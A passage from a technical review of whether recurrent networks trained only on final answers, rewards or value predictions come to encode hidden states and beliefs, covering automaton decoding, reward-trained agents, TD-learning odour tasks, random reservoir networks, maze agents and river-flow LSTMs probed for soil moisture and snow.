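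Accuracy improved when the decoder no longer had to distinguish every state. Michalenko and colleagues tried merging each pair of states, kept the merger that gave the most accurate decoding, and repeated this until two states were left. Fewer categories always make decoding easier, so they compared the result with random mergers. The chosen mergers gave higher accuracy, and merging a small share of the states was usually enough to reach 90 percent.

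They also tested whether the decoded states followed the automaton's rules. Let f be the decoder, δ the automaton's transition rule and α the map from original states to merged ones. For each symbol a_t, they checked whether

α(f(h_{t+1})) = α(δ(f(h_t), a_t))

that is, whether decoding after the symbol gives the same merged state as decoding before it and letting the automaton take one step. This score was also high after a few mergers. It is a stricter test than decoding alone, because it ties successive hidden states together.

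The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the procedure merged two states that both stood for a run of the letters a to d but in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, it tended to merge states that occurred at the same position in the string.

A network that classifies every string correctly can't merge two states of a minimal automaton, because some continuation would be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. So either these networks made errors on such continuations, or they kept distinctions that the decoders missed. Michalenko and colleagues thought the networks had probably merged states, partly because even a non-linear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted its own training data perfectly. Errors are plausible, since the networks only had to reach a threshold accuracy. A network that merged the two email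 states would no longer encode which part of the address it was reading, but this would cause few errors in training if few training strings depended on the distinction.

The random mergers control for the number of categories, but not for what an untrained network would do. The two email states both follow runs of the same few letters, so even an untrained network might give them similar hidden states if it mainly reflects its recent inputs. The same merger would then rank first.

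Other researchers have extracted an automaton from the network without assuming one in advance. Michalenko and colleagues trace this work back to the early 1990s. A common method groups similar hidden states into clusters, treats each cluster as an automaton state, and records which cluster follows which after each symbol. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead adapts L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether its current guess is right. The answers about particular strings come from the network's outputs, so an extracted automaton can describe the network's behaviour accurately without matching the way its hidden states are laid out.

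### An answer at the end or at every step

Giving the correct intermediate value after every symbol makes training much easier for recurrent networks. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this effect on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 5, for example, the running totals for 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of fifteen runs learned the task. Their tests included an LSTM trained on sequences of mixed lengths, the shortest having two numbers.

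| Modulus | Longest sequence | Sequences needed, final answer only | Sequences needed, answer at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 54 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 707 | 107 |
| 15 | 5 | 11,800 | 865 |
| 20 | 5 | not learned | 1,300 |

Part of the gap comes from the number of labels. With modulus 5, the average sequence has six numbers, so 107 sequences supply about 640 intermediate answers, close to the 707 final answers that the LSTM needed when trained on final answers alone. With modulus 15, the average length is 3.5, so 865 sequences supply about 3,000 intermediate answers, compared with 11,800 final answers. On this harder task, one intermediate answer was about as useful as four final ones. With modulus 20, final answers alone were not enough at any training size the team tried.

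With modulus 5, the LSTM needed 707 final answers when sequence lengths were mixed, but 5,900 when every sequence had exactly ten numbers. The answer to a short sequence is also an intermediate value of any longer sequence that begins with it, so a training set with many lengths gives some information about intermediate values even though every label is a final answer. Hupkes and colleagues also mixed short and long expressions, which may have helped their networks similarly.

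Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether the networks reuse the same update at every length. They divided the total number of sequences needed to train a separate network for each length by the number needed to train one network on all the lengths. A ratio above one means that learning one length helps with others. Recurrent networks trained only on final answers had ratios well above one, while the transformers' ratios were around one or below. The settings with high ratios were also the ones where networks handled sequences longer than any in training. This is good evidence that a recurrent network can learn to update a state step by step from final answers alone, although it comes from the amount of data the networks needed and not from their activations.

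Training a network with labels at every step doesn't guarantee that it learns a rule that works on longer sequences. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) used such labels to train a hybrid of recurrence and short-range attention to add up to forty numbers modulo 5. On sequences of eighty numbers, seven runs that differed only in their random seed averaged 69 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Guessing would give 20 percent. Adding longer-range attention to the top layer left the average about the same but cut the standard deviation to 8 points.

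*PAR* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that applies the same block repeatedly to track a series of permutations. Training every repetition on the final answer let the model handle series about twice as long as the training series. Training each repetition on the matching intermediate state did no better (about 1.8 times) unless it also kept the size of the state vector steady. When the model started from weights that already solved series of up to sixteen permutations in a single pass, it kept that solution and never learned a step-by-step one.

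A suitable network can learn to track state from occasional labels. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tests networks on Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of variables and only some values are shown. When sessions had 128 commands and showed a value every sixteen, only one of the designs tested, a version of the linear recurrent network DeltaNet, reliably learned to track the variables. In its layer 12, a single component consistently used the setting that makes its update a reflection, an operation that can swap two stored values. This evidence for an intermediate state comes from the form of the update rather than from a probe.

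### When the only signal is a reward

A reward at the end of an episode is harder to learn from than a final answer, because it doesn't include the correct answer. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained GRUs to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. At each step, the network had a one-half chance of getting to choose the next symbol; otherwise, the environment chose one at random. The network received every symbol as input but never the automaton's state, and got a reward of 1 if the episode ended in an accepting state. A GRU trained to predict the state after every symbol did so with 100 percent accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so the architecture had the capacity to track the state.

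On parity, where the state is whether the count of 1s is odd or even, networks trained with A2C, a weak training method, did no better than random play, and a linear probe for the state barely beat always guessing the most common state. With PPO, a stronger method, reward improved and the probe beat that baseline by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with about 46 for networks trained directly on the state. More A2C training didn't help on parity, but on a counter that cycles through three states, five times as much A2C training raised reward from 51 to 95 percent of the best achievable and the probe's lead over the baseline from 2 to 34 points.

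The gap between training on reward alone and training with state labels was wider for larger counters. Allchin compared PPO alone with PPO plus an auxiliary head trained to predict the true state. The probe's advantage under reward alone was 99 percent of its advantage with the head for counters with three states, and 31 percent for counters with eleven.

Allchin then tested 153 randomly generated automata. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. If two input sequences lead to different states in such an automaton, adding the same symbols to both will still lead to different states. The probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

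In these failures, the networks usually lacked the state because they hadn't learned the task. Of the 106 cases where the probe fell short, only two had rewards of at least 85 percent of the best achievable, and the median was 48 percent.

Allchin suggests that the cause is that random symbols quickly hide the effect of an early choice. On parity, one random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, whatever came before. If the network's later choices ignore the state, an early choice can affect the expected reward only when the network controls every later symbol. If it has control half the time, the chance that it controls all of the next ten symbols is 1 in 1,024. A network that isn't yet tracking the state therefore gets almost no signal to start. The argument doesn't apply to a network that already responds to later symbols, so it explains why learning is slow to start but doesn't prove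 that learning is impossible.

A decodable state did not always influence the network's choices. On a task that required the sequence to end in 101, Allchin altered the hidden state along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the network switched to the action that suited the new state. In two of five runs, it switched no more often than after a random change of the same size. In the other three, it switched more often, in up to 47 percent of cases.

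### From known algorithms to less artificial tasks

Hupkes (2020) chose artificial languages because a network can succeed on natural language by using shortcuts that nobody has thought to rule out. When a language's rules are known, researchers can generate unlimited test cases, check each hypothesis at every symbol, and find the cases where two hypotheses predict different results.

Researchers can still only test the strategies they think of. If a network kept one total for the numbers it had added and another for those it had subtracted, a linear probe could recover the running total perfectly by doing the subtraction itself.

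The structure of a toy task can also make it harder or easier than the tasks it represents. Allchin extracted automata from barcode-checking software and from seven real process logs, including logs for loan applications, billing and traffic fines. On the barcode checksum, a twenty-state permutation automaton, a probe of the reward-trained network stayed near chance, although direct training on the state worked perfectly. The seven automata from the process logs all had symbols that merge states, and the networks learned every one. These automata only approximate the original processes, and five of them had just two states. But the results suggest that parity and counting are unusually hard tests, because every symbol matters until the end. A network that fails them might still track a process in which later events make much of the past irrelevant.

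## Networks trained to predict reward, and whether they track the hidden state of the world

Allchin's agents that failed to track their automaton had usually also failed to learn the task. But most of the networks that researchers have tested for beliefs predict value, or collect reward, about as well as an ideal observer, so if a decoder can't find the belief in one of them, poor training is usually not the reason.

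### Temporal-difference learning

Value is a sum of future rewards, so a training method could wait for those rewards to arrive before correcting a prediction. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction one step later and uses the next prediction as a stand-in for all the rewards still to come. From the error δ_t = r_t + γ V̂_{t+1} − V̂_t, it calculates a change to the network's weights θ:

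Δθ = η δ_t ∇_θ V̂_t

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇_θ V̂_t is the direction of weight change that raises the current prediction fastest. The update therefore raises the prediction when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative.

Suppose an odour always comes two steps before a reward of one point, and the discount factor is 0.9. All predictions start at zero, and each update moves a prediction halfway to its target. On the first trial, only the prediction at the moment of the reward changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, the step before the reward has a target of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so its prediction rises to about 0.23. The prediction at the odour first rises on the third trial, to about 0.10. After many trials, the predictions settle at 0.81 at the odour, 0.9 one step later and 1 at the reward.

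A recurrent network receives no input between odour and reward, so it can tell those time steps apart only by its hidden state. Backpropagation through time therefore uses the error δ_t to adjust the weights that produce the hidden state as well as those of the output layer.

### The odour experiments

Hennig and colleagues took their first two tasks from an experiment on mice. Time advances in steps of 200 milliseconds. A reward comes six to fourteen steps after an odour, most often around ten. Nothing happens for the next ten steps, and then a new odour arrives with probability 1/8 at each step. In the first task, a reward follows every odour. In the second, one odour in ten has no reward, and no signal marks the omission. Each task has 25 states: fourteen for the steps between an odour and its reward, ten for the fixed pause, and one for the open-ended wait after it.

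In the always-rewarded task, the last event and the time since it determine the state exactly. In the omission task, an observer has to estimate the probability that a reward is still coming, which is 0.9 just after the odour, about 0.8 after ten steps without a reward, and zero after fourteen.

Twelve GRUs learned each task from 10,000 trials, with only the odours and rewards as input. The comparison was a "belief model" that calculates the exact belief at every step and learns only a value for each of the 25 states.

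They first compared prediction errors (δ_t), because dopamine neuron activity in mice resembles them. When a reward always comes, each step without one makes it more likely on the next, so a late reward is less surprising than an early one. When rewards are sometimes missing, a late reward is more surprising, because the observer has begun to expect no reward. Dopamine responses in mice showed both patterns, as did the errors of the trained GRUs, which became nearly identical to the belief model's.

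### Looking for the belief

Matching errors only show that the networks predicted value correctly. To look for the belief itself, Hennig and colleagues used linear regression to predict the 25 probabilities from the hidden state. On new trials, this probe explained 61 percent of the variance of the beliefs in the always-rewarded task and 67 percent in the omission task, compared with 38 and 41 percent for the same networks before training. Training on a single number had made the 25 probabilities easier to decode, although the linear probe left a third or more of their variance unexplained.

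A second decoder, a linear classifier, predicted the true state instead of the belief. It gave each of the 25 states a probability, and its score was the average log probability it gave the true state. No observer with the same observations can score higher on average than the exact belief. Decoders fitted to the trained networks came close to that score and scored much higher than those fitted to untrained networks.

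Both decoders treat each moment separately, so they don't test how the belief changes from step to step. During the open-ended wait, the next odour is equally likely at every step, so an empty step leaves the belief unchanged. The team looked for a matching fixed point in each network, a hidden state that stays the same as long as the input is blank. They ran each network on blank inputs from twenty different hidden states until its activity stopped changing. All but two of the networks had exactly one fixed point, which matched the wait for an odour. The other two, both trained on the always-rewarded task, had a second one for the wait for a reward. This is also consistent with the belief, because the wait for a reward never exceeds fourteen steps in that task, so the correct belief during a longer wait is undefined.

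They then measured how long a network takes to return to its fixed point after an odour (its odour memory) and after a reward (its reward memory). In the omission task, the belief takes about fifteen steps to return after an odour and about ten after a reward. Every trained network in both tasks had a longer odour memory than reward memory, and the untrained networks did not show this pattern. Every network from the always-rewarded task also had a longer odour memory than every network from the omission task, where a network has to reset once the last possible reward time has passed.

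The correct value, like the beliefs, keeps changing for up to fourteen steps after an odour and for ten steps after a reward, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict value would show the same difference in memory. The memory result is therefore good evidence that training fitted the network's memory to the timing of the task, but weaker evidence that the network tracks all 25 probabilities.

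A third task required memory across trials. Rewards came in blocks of five trials, all small or all ten times larger, and only the rewards indicated the block type. Here too, decoders recovered the beliefs and states better from trained networks than from untrained ones. In one example network examined closely, the activity between trials settled in different places during small-reward and large-reward blocks. Only one of these places was a true fixed point, since activity in the other eventually drifted to it. But the two stayed apart for longer than any pause in the training data, so the network could retain the block type for as long as the task required, which counting fixed points alone would not have revealed.

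Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, recorded dopamine activity in mice while weakening the link between a cue and its reward. Recurrent networks trained by temporal-difference learning developed states similar to those of the best hand-designed model, in which the estimated probability that the next trial is about to start rises during the pause between trials.

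### Accurate value from two hidden units

Hennig and colleagues repeated the omission task with networks of 2 to 100 units. Even the two-unit networks predicted value well, and their errors matched those of the belief model. The linear map to the beliefs was much less accurate for small networks than for large ones, and the state decoder also did worse. A network can therefore predict value almost perfectly without encoding the belief in a form a linear decoder can read.

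The regression score is low partly because a linear map from two units can only produce predictions that lie in a plane, whereas 25 probabilities that add up to one can vary in 24 independent directions. Suppose a single unit's activity rose steadily with the time since the odour in the always-rewarded task. Its activity would identify each of the fourteen steps exactly, but a linear map could only turn it into probabilities that rise or fall steadily. The correct probability of each state is one for a single step and zero before and after, so the regression would score badly even though the unit contained all the information about the state.

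The state decoder has less trouble with this because a classifier with linear scores can divide a line into successive intervals and assign each to a state. Its lower score suggests that the small networks also placed some states very close together. Before fitting the decoders, the team added noise equal to 5 percent of each unit's normal variation, enough to make closely spaced states hard to tell apart.

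Small networks resembled the belief as much as large ones did on the memory measure. Networks of every size, including those with two units, had a longer odour memory than reward memory.

### Random networks with a trained readout

In reservoir computing, engineers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the output layer, or readout. This works because a random network turns each input into many signals that develop differently over time. For example, an odour might raise two units to 1, after which one keeps 90 percent of its activity at each step and the other keeps 50 percent. Neither unit alone marks a particular moment, but the difference between them starts at zero, peaks at about 0.6 three steps after the odour, and then fades, so a readout with weights of 1 and −1 acts as a timer. With enough units, a weighted sum can approximate almost any response to past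 inputs, including a value or a belief.

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, explain the theory behind this. The classic design is the echo state network, whose update is

h_t = (1 − α) h_{t−1} + α tanh(W_in x_t + W_rec h_{t−1} + b)

Training leaves W_in, W_rec and b at their random starting values, and α sets how quickly new activity replaces old. Designers usually want the network to have the echo state property, which means that two copies started in different hidden states end up in the same state if they receive the same inputs. The hidden state then depends only on the inputs. A GRU with random weights may lack this property, but a readout can still work if its output doesn't depend on the parts of the hidden state that vary with the starting state.

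Hennig and colleagues built random networks of this type from GRUs with fifty units. They multiplied the random recurrent weights by a single number, the gain, which controls how long the network responds to an input. Over a range of gains, random networks with only the readout trained predicted value in the omission task nearly as well as fully trained networks. Linear decoders could also recover the beliefs and the true states from the random networks.

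The trained networks differed from the random ones only on the memory measure. At a gain of 1.9, which gave some of the best predictions, the random networks took around 200 steps to return to their fixed point after an odour, and about as long after a reward. They kept a long record of all their inputs, and the readout used the parts needed for prediction.

This weakens the regression result. The scores of 0.38 and 0.41 came from untrained networks with a standard initialisation, whose responses to each input faded quickly. A random network with a well-chosen gain is a harder baseline to beat, so the apparent improvement of roughly 0.25 from training depends partly on the choice of random network.

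Random networks don't always do this well. Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, trained networks of 5 to 40 units to predict a reward that came three steps after a cue. Untrained networks with a learned readout made larger value errors than trained networks at every size. The team attributes this to the lack of a reset between trials, which left an untrained network in a different state each time the cue arrived, so the readout couldn't easily treat these states as the same situation.

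Differences in how the two studies set up their random networks probably explain much of the disagreement. Hennig and colleagues used networks with gates and a gain chosen from a range, and calculated the final readout weights exactly from a session of a thousand trials. Tsurumi and colleagues used networks without gates, drew the network weights from a standard normal distribution, and trained the readout step by step.

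Tsurumi and colleagues also ran a stricter control, in which they shuffled the recurrent and input weights of a trained network. They did this in a version of the model that allowed only positive activity and positive readout weights. The shuffled networks predicted value somewhat better than ordinary random ones but worse than trained ones. Part of the benefit of training therefore came from the overall distribution of the weights, and part from which units they connected.

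The training rule is much simpler than backpropagation through time. It accounts only for the effect of the previous step, and it can send the error to the recurrent units through fixed random weights instead of the readout weights. Twelve-unit networks trained with it still produced smaller errors for late rewards than for early ones when every trial was rewarded, though this effect was small, and larger errors for late rewards when 40 percent of trials had no reward. The untrained networks did not reproduce this pattern well.

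Wang and colleagues tested random recurrent networks in agents that choose actions. They froze the random recurrent weights of GRUs and of linear recurrent units (LRUs), whose hidden state changes by a fixed linear rule, and trained the other layers. In a memory test, agents had to report a single cue after a delay. Trained LRUs always succeeded at delays of up to 512 steps, frozen LRUs at up to 256, and both trained and frozen GRUs at up to 128. Wang and colleagues also compared trained and frozen networks on three sets of tasks with hidden information, covering simple games, simulated robots and games played from images. On average, frozen GRUs earned 89 to 95 percent as much reward as trained GRUs, and frozen LRUs earned 95 to 111 percent as much as trained LRUs.

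These agents still learned a lot. A trained layer followed each frozen recurrent layer, so in agents with several recurrent layers, training shaped the input to the later frozen ones. Leaving the layers in between untrained too lowered the average score on the simple games from 0.464 to 0.392 for LRUs and from 0.386 to 0.341 for GRUs. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier agents with frozen networks that failed on three tasks, two of which required counting. A count gives old and recent events equal weight, so it is probably hard to recover from traces that fade.

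### Agents in mazes and on mountains

Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents that choose actions and so influence what happens next, unlike the networks in the odour tasks. Their networks predicted Q, the highest expected discounted reward after each possible action, and learned from a temporal-difference error with the target r + γ max Q, where the maximum is over the next actions. They trained five types of gated network, including LSTMs and GRUs, four times each on every task.

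In the T-maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction where the treasure lies either up or down. The agent sees the direction only at the start, and every position in the corridor looks the same. Finding the treasure earns 4 points and bumping into a wall loses 0.1. With a corridor of 50 steps, 51 positions and two possible layouts make 102 states before the end.

To measure how much the hidden state H reveals about the belief B, the team used mutual information:

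I(H; B) = E[ log₂ ( p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)) ) ]

Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent, and each additional bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. In the basic T-maze nothing is random after the start, so the correct belief is always certain. An agent that follows the best path is equally likely to be in each of the 102 states, so the mutual information is at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits.

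Calculating this quantity directly would require the joint distribution of hidden states and beliefs. The researchers instead trained a separate neural network T to give high scores to hidden states paired with their own beliefs and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. The expression

E_matched[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T]

can't exceed the true mutual information, whatever T is, so raising it as far as possible gives a lower bound. Estimates from a finite sample can be somewhat off.

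The best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits of mutual information. In a corridor twice as long, they reached about 7.0 of 7.66. In the shorter maze, mutual information correlated with the reward the agent collected at 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward. The LSTM did poorly on both.

The total does not show which part of the state a network encodes. Of the 6.67 bits, the position in the corridor accounts for 5.67 and the layout for only one. An agent could act perfectly with just the layout bit, by walking right until it sees the junction and then turning the correct way. A network that encoded its position perfectly but did not encode the layout would score 5.67 bits, yet it would choose the correct turn only by chance.

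Position matters for predicting value, however. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth about 1.5 points at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction, so the network must track how far the agent has come to predict value accurately. The high scores therefore probably reflect the training target more than what the agent needs in order to act.

The agent faces real uncertainty in a T-maze where it moves in a random direction 30 percent of the time, and in Mountain Hike, where it climbs towards a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude. A harder version of Mountain Hike also hides the direction the agent is facing. Because position is continuous, the team approximated the belief with a set of guesses, moving each guess as the agent moved and giving more weight to those that fitted the altitude readings. Mutual information rose with reward in all these tasks, with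 correlations of 0.55 to 0.60.

These correlations combine measurements from different network types and stages of training. Since both quantities rise as a network learns, they would correlate somewhat even if encoding the state more accurately did nothing to improve behaviour.

### Relevant and irrelevant variables

If training on value encourages a network to keep only what affects value, information about everything else should decline. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding one or four variables that wandered at random and had no effect on rewards. The agent received noisy observations of these variables along with its normal observations. In GRUs, information about the relevant state rose during training, while information about the added variables fell. Both trends continued long after the agent was behaving optimally. Merrill and Tsilivis similarly found that networks kept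 merging states after reaching perfect accuracy.

With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the GRU still had more information about them than about the relevant state. This doesn't mean that it treated them as more important, because four continuous variables that vary independently contain far more information than a maze with 102 states. A network could discard most of that information and still retain more bits about the irrelevant variables than about the maze. Whether each total rises or falls is therefore more informative than which total is larger.

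In one of the five network types, the bistable recurrent cell, information about irrelevant variables did not decline in the T-maze, even when there was only one such variable. With four irrelevant variables, this type also failed to learn the relevant state and collected little reward.

An agent that follows its own policy sees only a narrow range of histories, and its hidden state might track the belief only in those. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by measuring the mutual information between hidden state and belief in GRUs while replacing 0 to 100 percent of the agent's actions with exploratory ones. The information rose during training at every level, including fully random behaviour, though it was always lower when more actions were random. The networks had been trained with 20 percent exploratory actions, so they had already learned from some unusual histories. The researchers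 also note that predicting Q requires estimating the value of bad actions as well as good ones, which generally takes more information than choosing the best action.

### Hidden states that contain more than the belief

A network that stored its entire input history would have maximal mutual information with the belief, since the history determines the belief. To find out whether the network's hidden state contains only the belief, researchers also have to try to predict the hidden state from the belief.

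*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used a test of this kind. Its agents faced a new version of a task in each episode and had to work out which version it was, for instance which of two slot machines paid more often. For each agent, the researchers trained one network to map the agent's internal states to the ideal observer's beliefs and another to map the beliefs back to those states. They measured how far the mapped states were from the real ones, and how much reward the agent lost when its output layers acted on the mapped states instead.

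In most tasks, agents trained on reward alone collected nearly as much reward as the ideal observer. But the beliefs predicted the activity of their recurrent layers poorly, which means those layers held more than the belief. Testing only whether activity can be mapped to beliefs can also mislead. In the slot-machine task with fixed odds, the researchers could map even an untrained recurrent layer's activity to the beliefs with low error, because the layer kept a redundant record of the history and the mapping network could compute the beliefs from it.

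When the machines' odds changed over time, beliefs also predicted the last internal layer less accurately in the reward-only agents than in a second group of agents, described below. But the reward-only agents lost little reward when they acted on states calculated from the beliefs, so whatever the beliefs didn't predict in that layer apparently had little influence on their choices.

| Method | What it measures | What else can produce a good score |
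|---|---|---|
| Linear regression onto the belief | How much of the belief a weighted sum of the units can reproduce | A random network with enough units and a suitable gain |
| Mutual information | How much any decoder could learn about the belief from the hidden state | A network that stores its inputs without working out the belief |
| Odour memory compared with reward memory | How long each kind of input affects the hidden state | A network that keeps only what it needs for predicting value |
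| Mapping in both directions | Whether the belief and the hidden state determine each other | Mapping networks powerful enough to undo a complicated encoding |

The methods can give conflicting results for the same network. The two-unit GRUs scored poorly on regression but had memories of the right relative length, while the random networks scored well on regression but had memories of the wrong relative length. Either kind of network could have high mutual information, because that measure doesn't depend on the form of the encoding or on how quickly the network loses information that is no longer useful.

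The second group of agents learned their internal states by predicting the next observation and reward, and used the reward signal only to choose actions. Their last internal layer matched the belief more closely in both directions. They also learned two tasks that the reward-only agents failed to learn. In one, an agent can pay for a hint about which of ten machines has the highest payout. The reward-only agents learned to buy the hint but did not use it consistently.

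Hennig and colleagues suggest that a full belief would make a network more flexible, because it is sufficient for any task in the same environment. The evidence from Kuo and colleagues is mixed. They trained agents to find a treasure behind one of two doors, with a tiger behind the other. The clues were right 70 percent of the time in training and 80 percent in testing. In the test, the agents trained on prediction averaged −15.9 points, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agents averaged −25.6. However, the reward-only agents had already scored below the best possible with the 70 percent clues, so the gap may come from weaker learning of the original task as well as from a less belief-like hidden state.

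## River-flow models compared with independent estimates of soil moisture and snow

The networks in the odour and maze experiments learned from simulated worlds whose rules the researchers had written. A river model learns from a real landscape, where water can take anything from hours to years to reach a gauge. Hydrologists often describe a catchment, the area that drains to one point on a river, as a set of stores that fill and empty. In the simplest version, a single store S releases a fixed share k of its water each day:

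Q_t = k S_{t-1}, and S_t = S_{t-1} + P_t − Q_t

Here P_t is the day's precipitation and Q_t is the flow. If the store holds 100 mm, k is 0.1 and no rain falls, the flow is 10 mm on the first day, 9 mm on the second and 8.1 mm on the third.

If a catchment has only one store of water, the amount left can be calculated exactly from the flow. Snow makes this impossible, because two catchments can have the same flow in January but very different snowpacks, and the difference affects the flow only in spring. A network that predicts flow accurately all year therefore has to keep some information about the winter's snow, even if its training data contain no snow measurements.

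*Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* (De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LSTM cell has nearly the same form as such a store, with gates in place of the fixed share k. An LSTM can therefore easily imitate a store of water, but the standard design doesn't require it to. A cell can hold any mixture of precipitation, temperature and catchment attributes, and the change in its contents doesn't have to equal inflow minus outflow.

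### Decoding soil moisture and snow in Britain

Lees and colleagues trained an LSTM with 64 cells on the flow of 669 British rivers. They fitted linear probes that use the cell state to predict soil moisture at four depths and snow depth, measured as the equivalent depth of water. Each probe used the same weights in every catchment, so it could do well only if the network encoded the quantity in much the same way everywhere.

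The reference values came from ERA5-Land, a modelled dataset with a 9 km grid. The team averaged them over each catchment and calculated their correlation with the probe's output.

| Quantity | Median correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soil moisture, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Soil moisture, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Soil moisture, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.59 |
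| Snow depth, in 33 snowy catchments | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract gives the main results as R² above 0.8, but the scores in its results section are correlations. The paper also equates the snow correlation of 0.84 with 84 percent of the variance explained, when the correct figure is about 71 percent. Even the squared correlations can overstate R², because errors in the average level lower R² but don't affect correlation.

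Those errors were large in some catchments. The probe's predictions rose and fell with soil moisture but tended to centre on the British average, so the errors were largest in unusually wet or dry places. A small non-linear probe largely corrected this. The network's inputs include 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, so the non-linear probe may have used traces of them in the cell state to estimate the local average.

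Lees and colleagues suggest that the weaker result for the deepest layer may be due to its looser connection to river flow. Another possible reason is that the LSTM receives only one year of weather data, while deep soil can still reflect earlier conditions.

The snow probe failed when the team fitted it to all 669 catchments. Its weights all went to zero because snow matters in so few British catchments and the fitting method, elastic net, penalises large weights. The same kind of probe on the same LSTM reached 0.84 when the team fitted it only to the 33 catchments where more than 5 percent of precipitation falls as snow, so the LSTM did contain the snow information that the first probe missed.

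The fitting method affected the soil moisture results too. *Response to Reviewers for Manuscript*, the team's published reply to a referee, reports that ordinary regression, without the penalty, produced flat predictions. This is odd because ordinary regression minimizes squared error on the fitting data, so the cause was probably numerical.

The team also tried a satellite-based estimate of near-surface soil moisture, and the median correlation fell to 0.64. But the median correlation between the satellite estimate and ERA5-Land was only 0.50, so much of the drop may come from the reference estimates rather than the network.

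### Single cells that behave like snow

In an earlier study, *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate ten-cell LSTM on each of two American river basins, one snowy and one without snow. They compared each cell with the stores of an established hydrological model. In the snowy basin, some cells correlated strongly with the model's snowpack.

They then examined one year of values from the cell with the highest correlation. To find what drove it, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates each input's contribution by tracking how the cell responds as the inputs move from zero to their actual values. Precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, but only when temperatures were around or below freezing. The value grew from October and fell as the weather warmed.

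This is weaker evidence than the British results. It covers two basins, and picking the best of ten cells makes a high correlation more likely. Each correlation also covers a single year, so any cell that rises in winter and falls in summer would correlate somewhat with snow. The cells matched the model's groundwater store better in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the flow, which doesn't fit the hydrology and which Kratzert and colleagues couldn't explain.

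The same method gave better evidence that the network uses its memory. In the snowy basin, predictions during the spring melt depended on about 140 to 150 days of past weather, reaching back to the start of the snow season, while summer predictions depended on fewer than 20. The network must therefore carry information from winter into spring. But in the basin without snow, predictions also depended on up to about 120 days of past weather, so a long memory alone doesn't imply that the network represents stored snow.

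### How much the weather record explains

The British LSTM's only inputs are the weather and fixed catchment attributes, so the probe may have computed much of the soil moisture estimate itself, as it could with the random networks in the odour task. Cells that add each day's precipitation and lose their content at different rates would rise in wet spells and fall in dry ones without any training on river flow, and a linear probe could combine them into a fairly good estimate of soil moisture. This is more of a concern because the reference, ERA5-Land, itself calculates soil moisture from weather and doesn't directly take in soil measurements, so a good enough summary of past weather should reproduce it.

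As controls, Lees and colleagues paired the cell states from each catchment with soil moisture from a different catchment and, separately, shifted the data by 180 days. Correlations fell from 0.84–0.90 with the unaltered data to 0.68–0.76 with the wrong catchment and 0.26–0.63 with the wrong time of year.

The controls show that the match is specific to the place and time, but weather is too, so a regression on past weather would also do worse with data from the wrong catchment or season. Lees and colleagues reported neither a regression of this kind nor a probe of an untrained LSTM, so their controls don't show how much training on flow contributed to the match.

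*Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimates with soil moisture sensors at 28 stations in the southern Great Plains of the United States. A regression on past rain and evaporation, fitted separately to each station, had a median correlation of 0.79 with the sensors, and ERA5-Land had 0.71. The paper's own network, LandWM, had 0.82. It was trained on satellite measurements of the land, not on soil moisture or river flow. These figures don't transfer directly to Britain, but they show that a simple regression on weather records can reach a correlation of about 0.8.

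Changing the weather and checking the response is a stricter test. Li and colleagues also trained a version of their model with a GRU in place of the equations that conserve water. Its soil moisture store tracked the sensors almost as well, at 0.81. But when they added a storm of 20 to 50 mm to only the station's grid cell, the store rose by just 0.002, whereas sensor readings rose by 0.108 after natural storms of that size. When they added the same storm to the whole region, the store rose by 0.112, about the right amount. Real storms cover many grid cells, so the GRU had probably learned to rely on regional rain. LandWM responded well to the local storm but too weakly to the regional one.

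LSTMs trained on flow can also respond wrongly to unusual weather. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran physical tests on river models, including one such LSTM. The LSTM passed basic checks, such as producing more runoff from a wetter catchment. But as the tests raised rainfall to ten times the largest storm, only 7 percent of the added rain came out as runoff. Soil that can hold 320 mm can't absorb 526 mm, so whatever the network stored in place of soil water, it hadn't learned that soil can fill up. It also failed a test in which snow fell as rain instead.

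### How many stores a river needs

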